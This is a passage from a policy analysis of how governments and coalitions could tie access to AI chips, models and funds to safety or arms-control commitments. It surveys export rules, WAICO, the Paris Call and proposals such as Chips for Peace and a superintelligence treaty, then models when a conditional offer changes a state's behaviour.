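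A health ministry that orders a full package through the American AI Exports Program gets a system with no Chinese suppliers, and replacing one layer later may be expensive, so the purchase itself aligns the buyer against China. The Commerce Department encouraged applicants to look for markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The programme may have less influence than this suggests. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that it should serve as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a company would have made the sale without help, the programme gives the buyer nothing extra that could justify a condition.

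### When access to models stops

A foreign customer can lose access to a model much faster than to chips. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the American company Anthropic, citing national security. Anthropic took the models offline on 12 June to comply, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Foreign customers had not broken any promise and could do nothing to restore their access.

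A few days after the shutdown, the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrialised democracies, met in France and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. It would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models, chiefly for cyber defence against rivals such as China, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. This would make political alignment a condition of access. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. He also promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation failed.

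### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, though WAICO is independent of the UN.

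The founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to EIN Presswire's summary of the event, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It aims to promote international cooperation and governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The published summaries mention no mandatory safety standards, inspections or penalties, and no requirement that members avoid American technology. Members may take on more specific duties once WAICO starts work.

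The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. He also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The offer came from China, and the announcement did not limit it to WAICO members.

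Training is a modest benefit compared with hundreds of thousands of chips, though it suits countries that are short of engineers. China can't take training back once it has provided it, so Beijing has little means of enforcing a condition later. Beijing may mainly want goodwill and support for its view of AI governance. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, an apparent reference to American export controls.

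### The Paris Call for AI Security

The Paris Call, which France announced on 9 November 2026, is about the risks of AI models themselves. Macron listed three priorities in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Under the Call, developers promise to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Assessments should cover malicious use and loss of human control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

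The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The companies that joined included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so a company could sign and change very little.

At Bridgetown, Macron proposed making market access depend on accepting the Call's principles. This would mainly pressure developers that have not signed the Call, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have.

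France could not impose this condition alone, because the European Union sets the trade rules for its single market, and the EU sent no official representative to the talks on the Call. Regulators would also have to turn broad principles into testable requirements. A principle of independent assessment, for example, does not specify who chooses the assessor or which results would keep a model off the market.

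Smaller countries have much less leverage. Sierra Leone took part in the talks, but an American AI company would lose little by leaving Sierra Leone's market. Smaller countries could still use the published assessments when deciding what to buy.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Benefit | Condition | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule (never enforced) | About 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Secure data centres; for the higher quota, export controls aligned with the US | Licence reviews and a running count of chips | Refusal of further licences |
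| November 2026 export rule | Access to American chips | A licence before supplying much compute to Chinese companies | Customer checks and some monthly reports | Lost access to chips; possible trade restrictions on the country |
| Qatar deal | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Security against diversion | Monitoring by BIS | None announced |
| American AI Exports programme | Complete AI packages, with help on licences and finance | No Chinese companies in the package; mostly American hardware | Commerce Department review | Exclusion from the programme |
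| WAICO | Membership of a new AI organisation | General principles | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call with Macron's proposal | Access to markets | Risk assessments, incident warnings and ways to interrupt models | Independent assessment | Loss of market access |

### Choosing between suppliers

A government can join China's organisation, WAICO, and still buy American chips. Indonesia helped found WAICO in July and became one of the five countries with a new American licence requirement in November. BIS gave diversion as its reason and did not mention WAICO. Indonesian companies can still apply for chips, and American companies can still build data centres in Indonesia without a licence if their suppliers file the monthly reports. An Indonesian official could also attend a Chinese training course without affecting this access.

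The choice is harder for data-centre operators. An operator in Kuala Lumpur with 5,000 American chips would need an American licence to rent most of them to a Chinese AI company. If it rented them without one, it could lose its supply of chips, and Malaysia could face trade restrictions. The operator could instead buy Huawei's chips for its Chinese customers, but CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind, and BIS's warning about Ascend chips adds a legal risk. Huawei has since unveiled a larger system for training AI models, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so the gap in quality may narrow.

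Rivalry between suppliers strengthens some countries' bargaining position much more than others'. The American exports programme favours markets where a buyer might otherwise choose Chinese technology, so a government that has money to spend and a serious bid from Huawei may get a better American offer. A country that cannot afford either package has less to bargain with. It can accept Chinese training, order a few American chips and look for a grant to pay for them.

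A government also has to judge how long any terms will last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government announced one set of chip rules, dropped it, drafted and withdrew another, and issued a third. These changes give a ministry another reason to run essential services on a downloaded model.

Neither supplier rewards a country for adopting strong AI safety rules. A fund that required such rules would therefore impose a condition that the recipient's other suppliers do not, and some governments might prefer those suppliers. The fund also could not replace American conditions with its own. Suppose it used American chips to build a cluster in Nairobi for all of East Africa. Somalia and South Sudan are on the American list of arms-embargoed countries, so the cluster would need a licence to supply more than the equivalent of several hundred chips to companies in either country,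 even if both governments had met all the fund's conditions.

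## Which proposals trade AI benefits for safety or arms-control commitments?

Several researchers, and the head of a large AI company, have proposed giving countries access to advanced AI in return for safety rules or limits on dangerous development. Most of these plans would provide chips and models, and none includes a fund with a budget and a source of money. Some plans are mainly for poorer countries, some are for allies with useful industries, and a few are for China.

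Many of the proposals are modeled on nuclear policy, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with civilian reactors. In the AI versions, chips replace uranium as the ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold.

### Chips in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from countries outside the coalition.

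The regulation would cover only models that could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone engineer a pathogen. Members would have such models tested before release, and would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing. Each government could regulate all other AI as it liked. A country where nobody trains frontier models would have little to regulate. It would mainly contribute by promising not to become a haven for developers trying to escape the rules elsewhere.

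In return, the states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for members that gain less. A recipient might choose subsidised use of a frontier model, help with adapting it to local needs, reserved computing time, training or cash. O'Keefe sees these benefits partly as compensation for the burden of the rules. He wants likely recipients to help design the package from the start for two reasons: many developing countries feel similar nuclear programmes gave them less than they were promised, and China may offer technology on easier terms.

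A central organisation would negotiate the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance. If a country broke the rules, the coalition could expel it, and it would then lose access to frontier hardware and software. Countries that never joined would also face export controls.

A comment in a Harvard law journal, JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, supports the plan but questions what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology, since recipients might give nothing back or even use the technology against it. O'Keefe's essay already partly answers this by arguing that a credible promise of shared prosperity would compete with China's development programmes and make other countries more willing to accept safety rules. The comment also warns that excluded countries might learn to make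 their own chips and form a rival bloc. It therefore favours inviting some countries that don't share American values but could become technologically independent. O'Keefe leaves that option open, and concedes that the plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and were not a member.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to chips to reward countries for meeting AI safety standards. An International AI Agency would set the standards, check compliance, and promote wider access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could buy again once it had fixed the problem.

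Belfield expects this leverage to last because chips go out of date within a few years. A government could stockpile chips, stop complying, and keep using them, but its developers would soon fall behind. The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so it would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

Belfield lists three drawbacks of his plan. Controls encourage smuggling and attempts to do without the controlled chips. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that lets only some countries have advanced chips. China might see the agreement as hostile. He replied in 2024 that American export controls already affected the whole market and were likely to stay, so his plan would at least give excluded countries a way back into the market.

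That reply is weaker now that the United States has dropped its worldwide licence requirement and considers some chip sales to China. Many countries would probably see a Secure Chips Agreement as a threat to their access to chips they can already buy.

Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. Members would join mostly by contributing money and resources. Taiwan could contribute chip manufacturing, Canada engineers and cheap electricity, and the Netherlands the machines that make advanced chips. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries. Concentrating frontier training in one project might make it safer, since several governments would have to agree on decisions and fewer companies would be racing. Belfield rates this plan as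 more legitimate and safer than private or purely national projects, but less feasible than either.

Allies could bargain over the terms because the United States needs their factories. If it tried to go ahead alone, allies could withhold supplies or start their own project, though Belfield doubts that East Asian governments would risk losing American military protection. A country with no chip industry and little money would have nothing comparable to offer.

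### Offers to rivals

China already has a large AI industry, so it would give up far more than a country without one if it agreed to stop developing certain systems. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen considers an exchange in which the United States would give such a rival AI tools that are mainly useful for defence, such as systems for detecting cyberattacks. In return, the rival would stop some high-risk development and promise not to steal American models. This might give the leading American developers enough time to slow down and do more safety work.

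Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from "power sharing". Access to a monitored medical model would help the recipient without changing its balance of power with the United States. Copies of the most advanced models, or a veto over how the United States uses them, would change that balance. Justen suspects that China would demand some form of power sharing before giving up its own advanced programme. Otherwise the United States could break its promise and keep its models, leaving China with neither the benefits nor its own programme.

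A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes one such arrangement, in which the United States and China would run a joint laboratory, train a single base model, and adapt a version of it for each country. They would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with the same model but far less hardware could run far fewer copies. The plan would give both sides a reason not to race, but it would require the United States to give its main rival nearly equal power.

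Justen suggests several ways to make an American promise more believable. The two sides could begin with small, reversible steps, so that China might pause a programme without dismantling it. Each side could also deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if it broke the deal. But these measures might stop working if one country's AI eventually made it so powerful that nobody could punish it, a problem Justen leaves unsolved. Another difficulty is that American companies, not the government, own most of what Washington would be offering.

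Payments for restraint can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. If China expected a large payment for slowing down, it might first speed up to raise the price. A country without an advanced programme might start one to have something to give up. Justen thinks good policy design and diplomacy could probably manage such risks, but does not explain how.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a more confrontational offer in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use its control of chips to get ahead in AI and gain a military advantage. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated, until their best choice was to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei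 compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

In *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political scientist Anders Corr (2025) welcomed the strategy and added to its demands. China would also have to stop its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would later use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, which Corr hopes would lead to democratic reform. This last step makes the offer much less attractive to China's leaders, who might trade some military ambitions for better medicine but are unlikely to accept medicine as part of a plan to end one-party rule.

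The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that Amodei's plan is dangerous even for the countries making the offer. He says that if democracies race to build more powerful AI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, so the winner could lose control of it and everyone would suffer. In his view, neither side could then enjoy the benefits Amodei wants to share.

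Tegmark instead proposes that the United States and China each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but could not build systems that nobody knew how to control. The two governments could later press other countries to follow. On this view, nobody needs to offer China anything in return for restraint, because restraint already benefits China. His disagreement with Amodei depends partly on whether people losing control of AI seems more likely than dictators using it to stay in power permanently.

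Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other while denying them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control of AI, and would have to reject the use of AI for repression. They would also help spread AI's benefits to developing countries, for instance by aligning their rules for approving new drugs. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" with the democracies could join later if they met the standards.

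This version includes more safety rules than the 2024 one. Amodei now wants the United States to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block unsafe releases. That would partly address Tegmark's fear about cutting corners, although the coalition would still try to stay ahead of China. Its members would also build AI-powered drones and cyberdefences together. The coalition's conditions would limit what members do with AI at home but strengthen their armed forces.

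Current Affairs, an American political magazine, has called Amodei's broader idea of an alliance of democracies a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations". Amodei has a commercial interest in the policy, because tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Governments considering the offer would have reason to take that interest into account, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

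### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The treaty, which China would help to lead, is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers have shown that they can do so safely, which might take decades. The MIRI researchers think such a system could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable.

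The United States and China would form an executive council and could later admit other powerful states. They would also need nearly every other country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

The agreement would mainly limit training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers would have to use approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Members could keep using existing models, but nobody could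 train another one on that scale.

Besides limiting training, the agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit would, after two years, achieve what once took nine times as much computing, or more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills.

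Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, which is a reasonable rate, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level of training, so a small hidden cluster would not be very useful for building superintelligence. But it could pass the 10²² threshold for requiring approval in about a week, so inspectors might miss some of the smaller runs above that threshold.

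Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. They would try to tell whether the owners were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that controls built into the chips could later make some of these visits unnecessary. The agreement also explicitly exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

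Suppose a health ministry with 64 advanced chips wants to train a model to read chest X-rays. If its country joined, the ministry could move the chips to a monitored facility, train the model and use it in hospitals. Training would probably take far less than 10²² FLOP, so it would need no special approval. The ministry could also run existing general-purpose models, but it couldn't help develop much more powerful ones.

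If the country refused to join, it would lose access to the chips, because Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips and factories that could, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence. Members would start with export controls and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Each member would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them.

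Scher and colleagues name security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as the incentives for joining. The health ministry would mostly keep the ability to do what it could do before the agreement, but with inspectors present. A country with no chips would gain the right to acquire some, but would still have to pay for them. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join because they come to fear superintelligence, or because the United States and China press them to. The benefits play a smaller part than in *Chips for Peace*.

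Allowing any access also makes the agreement less secure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with a large stock of chips could break the agreement and train a dangerous model before others had time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips to preserve the safe uses of AI, and they hope inspections and strong enforcement will make up for the shorter warning time.

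They also answer the objection that governments could abuse the power to inspect data centres and track researchers. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligent system, which would be a much greater concentration of power. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control. Even so, two governments would initially run the executive council, and a small country would have to trust both.

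The authors accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stricter ones as political support grows.

### When sharing itself is the danger

O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a country leave the coalition with chips and model weights, undermining the rules that the benefits were meant to support. Amodei's coalition would face the same problem, since its members would share chips freely, but his essay does not discuss what would happen if a member left.

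Justen describes ways to share less than the full technology. The United States could provide a specialised medical model instead of a general-purpose one, or a model one to three generations old. If it offered only revocable access, it could also monitor requests and filter dangerous answers. These measures are less reliable against a recipient who keeps every visible promise while secretly using the model to plan cyberattacks. Wider access can also give thieves more opportunities to steal the model's weights.

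The risk has grown since the earlier proposals. In 2024, O'Keefe could cite a test in which language models gave little help to people planning a simulated biological attack. By June 2026, Amodei was arguing that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. As the frontier advances, a model three generations old could still be capable of serious harm, so its age alone would not make it safe to share.

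This also affects the MIRI agreement, which assumes that countries can keep using existing AI safely if nobody trains anything much stronger. Scher and colleagues recognise that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by being used, governments have to control its use as well as its training. The later a treaty begins, the more existing models might need such controls, and the less freely members could share them.

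Withholding AI can spread dangerous capabilities as well. A country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to smuggle them, make its own or find methods that need fewer of them. The coalition would have little chance to monitor the result in any of these cases. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for specialised tools and supervised services that meet a real need, and weakest for the weights of a powerful general-purpose model.

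### Access, money and the intended recipients

The table compares the proposals by who makes the offer, what they provide, what they ask for, and what follows a refusal.

| Proposal | Who offers | Benefit | Demand | If a country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | US and democratic allies | Model access, computing time, training or cash | Frontier AI regulation and non-proliferation | Export controls on chips and possibly cloud computing |
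| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries in the chip supply chain | Permission to buy the newest chips in bulk | Compliance with international safety standards | No large purchases of the newest chips |
| Allied AI partnership | US, allies and companies | A share in jointly trained models | Money, chips, energy or skills | Exclusion from the project |
| Strategic benefit sharing | US | Money, AI tools, security help or a say in decisions | Safety commitments, or limits on rival development | Loss of the offered benefits |
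| Amodei's coalition, 2024 version | Democracies | AI's benefits | Support for democracy; rivals stop competing | Isolation and a stronger military opponent |
| Amodei's coalition, 2026 version | Democracies | Chips, economic benefits and joint defence | Safety standards and no AI-powered repression | No chips or chipmaking equipment for adversaries |
| Superintelligence agreement | US and China | Supervised use of chips and existing AI | No large training runs or restricted research | No AI chips, then sanctions or disruption |

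*Chips for Peace* comes closest to a benefit-sharing fund, because it would require richer members to pay for programmes in other countries. But O'Keefe doesn't say how much these members would pay or who would manage the money, and he lists funding as an unsolved problem. Justen includes cash and shares in AI investment funds among many possible benefits, without choosing between them. In the other plans, the main reward is access to chips, models or a joint project.

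In 2023, Lewis Ho and co-authors proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership between governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced systems and make them available to countries that lack them. It would therefore need staff and a budget, not just permission for its members to buy chips. A draft treaty from the same year, which would cap the computing power used to train AI, also calls for benefit sharing, but as a general duty rather than a reward for complying. The promised benefits would still give a government a reason to want the treaty, but less reason to keep its rules afterwards than if the benefits depended on compliance.

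France considered money and rules together before its 2025 AI summit. According to Belfield, the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a world organisation to set binding standards. The three initiatives were separate, and Belfield does not describe the money as a reward for accepting the standards.

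The proposals also differ in how much restraint they could secure. A poor country with no frontier developers would give up little by joining *Chips for Peace*, but its promise would do little to slow the most dangerous work. An ally such as the Netherlands could contribute much more, because access to its chipmaking machines helps determine who can build advanced AI at all. China's restraint would matter most, but its government would probably want more than subsidised access to American models. A fund for health clinics and national computing centres might persuade poor countries, but a bargain with China would have to address military power and control over the technology itself.

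## When would a conditional offer change what a state does?

A government has reason to accept a conditional offer if the benefit is worth more to it than what it must give up, and to keep its promise only if cheating would probably leave it worse off. A simple model of these two choices suggests that a fund of the size the UN has discussed could pay for incident reporting or safety standards in poor countries, but would be too small to persuade a country to stop AI development it values in billions of dollars.

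### A model of joining and complying

Suppose a fund offers a country computing time if the country stops a certain kind of AI development and lets inspectors confirm that it has stopped. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Value of the conditional benefit | To be worked out |
| S | Cost of accepting inspection and rules | $2 billion ÷ 4 = $0.5 billion |
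| G | Gain from unrestricted AI development | $2 billion |
| A | Outside option lost by signing, such as a rival supplier's offer | $1 billion |
| d | Chance that inspectors catch cheating and the benefit stops | 0.5 |

A country that signs and keeps its word receives C and pays S. A country that refuses keeps both G and A. A country therefore joins if C − S ≥ G + A. In the example, C must be at least 0.5 + 2 + 1, or $3.5 billion.

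Once the country has joined, it can still develop the forbidden AI in secret. It would gain G by cheating but lose C with probability d, so its expected loss is dC. It complies if dC ≥ G. S and A don't appear here because the country has already let in the inspectors and turned down the rival supplier, whether or not it cheats. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, C must be at least $4 billion for the country to comply.

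The joining condition applies to a government that means to comply, but one that plans to cheat will sign for less. It expects to gain G, pay S and keep the benefit half the time, which beats refusing once C passes $3 billion. An offer between $3 billion and $4 billion would therefore get such a government to sign but not to restrain itself, so a fund that raised its offer only until countries started signing would stop too early.

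Better inspection reduces the payment needed to secure compliance. If d rises to 0.8, compliance needs only $2.5 billion, less than the $3.5 billion needed for joining. If d falls to 0.25, compliance needs $8 billion. The economist Scott Barrett (1998) argues that international cooperation is limited mainly by the difficulty of deterring free riding, in which states enjoy the results of an agreement without contributing, and less by the difficulty of enforcing compliance. In this example, joining requires more money than compliance only if d is above about 57%. Inspectors might reach that level for a large data centre but not for a small team working in secret.

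This very simplified model treats a country as one decision-maker that cares about average outcomes and chooses once. It also assumes that a cheat keeps the whole of G even after getting caught, that losing the benefit is the only penalty, and that the fund always pays what it promised. Some of these assumptions matter a lot. If getting caught also ended the forbidden project before it paid off, $2 billion would be enough to secure compliance. S could also be negative, because a government may want accident reporting for its own sake. The fund would then be paying for a law the country might have passed anyway.

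### What $33 million could buy

If the UN fund's $3 billion were divided equally among the 92 vulnerable states, each would get $33 million, less than 1% of what the country in the example would need. Even the whole $3 billion would be $500 million too little to get that country to join and $1 billion too little to get it to comply.

The calculation is very different for a country with no advanced AI to give up, because G is close to zero. If running an incident-reporting system would cost it $5 million, and signing would mean losing $10 million of help from another supplier, any offer above $15 million is worth accepting. With G so low, the country also has little reason to cheat afterwards. On these numbers, $33 million could buy incident reporting, security standards for data centres, or a small office to test AI models.

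A $33 million offer could buy real restraint only from a country that put a very low value on what it was giving up. With a 50% chance of detection, the offer secures compliance if that value (G) is below about $16 million, roughly the cost of 500 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. This conclusion would hold even if my example values were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Whose restraint would the money buy?

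The countries that most need the fund have the least frontier AI to give up, while those whose restraint matters most, above all the United States and China, don't need it.

Offering more money might not change what leading states do, because money may not offset the costs they are weighing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when they believe their survival is at stake. But it also argues that racing to build superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would prefer not to race if it believed its rival wouldn't either. On that view, each state needs evidence that its rival won't race, which a grant doesn't provide.

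*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives partial support to this idea. It models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, self-interest leads them to slow down without any payment. In between, either outcome is possible. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, G depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is, and a government that thought it dangerous enough would slow down without being paid.

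Supporters of conditions have several replies to the point about poor recipients. One is that a country with no frontier AI today may have some later. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cited, and at constant chip prices, a project that needs $2 billion of computing now would need about $74 million of it in three years. A promise is cheap to buy now, while the country has nothing to give up. But whether the country complies later depends on what the forbidden work is worth to it then. A country that signed in return for $33 million would have little reason to comply once that work was worth billions, unless the benefit had grown too or the rules had become part of its own law and practice.

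A country's promise can also be useful when it has no AI companies of its own, because developers who face limits at home could rent a data centre in a country that has none. Such cheating may be fairly easy to spot. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. If a host could earn $25 million from a forbidden customer and inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing, the risk of losing a benefit worth about $28 million would be enough to deter it. However, many countries with large data centres are too rich to qualify for the fund, and the United States already has more leverage over them through its export licences.

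Smuggled chips also have to pass through some country's ports. A fund could pay for customs checks there and ask recipients to report chip shipments to an international registry, one of the options Sastry and colleagues discuss. The government would lose little by agreeing, since the national treasury may earn almost nothing from smuggling. A customs officer who takes bribes from smugglers would lose more, and a grant to the ministry wouldn't make up for that lost income.

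Finally, poor countries have votes at the UN. The 92 vulnerable states make up nearly half of its members, and in November 2026 a Russian draft on AI passed in committee with only 79 votes in favour. Their support could help create common standards, but a General Assembly resolution on AI would not force the United States or China to follow them, and votes that a fund had visibly paid for would carry less authority. Their membership of a trading group might matter more than their votes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. It also describes a system in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Each state that joined such a system would enlarge the market that a careless developer could lose.

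These replies justify asking poor recipients to secure data centres, track chips and report incidents, but they add little to the case for arms-control conditions.

### Sharing technology to stop a race

A rival that would refuse money to stay out of an AI race might accept technology instead. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states racing towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage and impose a lasting cost on the loser. Neither state knows how many discoveries away the breakthrough is.

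In each round, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research can produce an ordinary discovery that is useful straight away, or the breakthrough. It can also cause an accident that harms both states. At the end of the round, the leader can give the laggard some of its knowledge.

Two states can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either side breaks the deal, they return to competing permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

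Whether the leader and the laggard accept this deal depends on how far apart they are. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so it prefers to race. A laggard that is far behind would take the deal, but it poses so little threat that the leader would rather keep its discoveries. In one worked case, both states accept only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it races, and if it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

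A higher cost of losing the race can make this kind of deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut that cost to a quarter of its original value, the laggard would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader refused to share at any distance because it had less to fear from a race.

Sharing is unnecessary if ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, because a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up on its own. It doesn't work if those discoveries are worth a great deal compared with the damage from accidents, because both states then race however large the gap between them. This second result is discouraging because ordinary AI products have become much more valuable since 2022.

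The deal can sometimes survive without full inspection. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. The laggard is better off not cheating if the breakthrough is probably far away or accidents are harmful enough. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. If the leader makes no discoveries for a while, it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager still think that real agreements will often need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

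The model has only two states, and neither can attack or sabotage the other. It also assumes that both know what counts as one unit of knowledge, so the leader can keep the gap constant. Real transfers would be much less exact, and sharing too much could be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model and finds that a laggard that is not very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing enough to close the gap could remove that restraint.

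For a benefit-sharing fund, the main lesson is that offering a country benefits to leave the AI race makes sense only if that country is a serious competitor. Such a deal might suit the United States and China if the gap between them were neither too small nor too large. A country with unreliable electricity is so far behind that the leader has no need to offer it a reason to stop competing. The leader may have excellent reasons to help that country other than slowing a rival.

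### Paying members and excluding others

If several countries make AI safer, countries that did nothing are safer too, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. Climate treaties have the same problem, and Barrett has spent much of his career studying how to design treaties that address it.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to attract enough members, make them comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. It is easy to achieve one of these by sacrificing another. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous accounting for the carbon absorbed by their land and forests before they would ratify it. Kyoto gained members but required less of them. If an AI fund's organisers were eager to announce a long list of members, they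 would be under similar pressure to weaken its conditions.

One solution is to combine the agreement with an excludable benefit, meaning one that members can deny to outsiders. Trade is excludable, as is joint research, at least while members keep the results to themselves, but a safer climate is not. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes proposals in which a country that won't cooperate on the environment loses the benefits of cooperation on technology. An AI fund with governance conditions would do something very similar.

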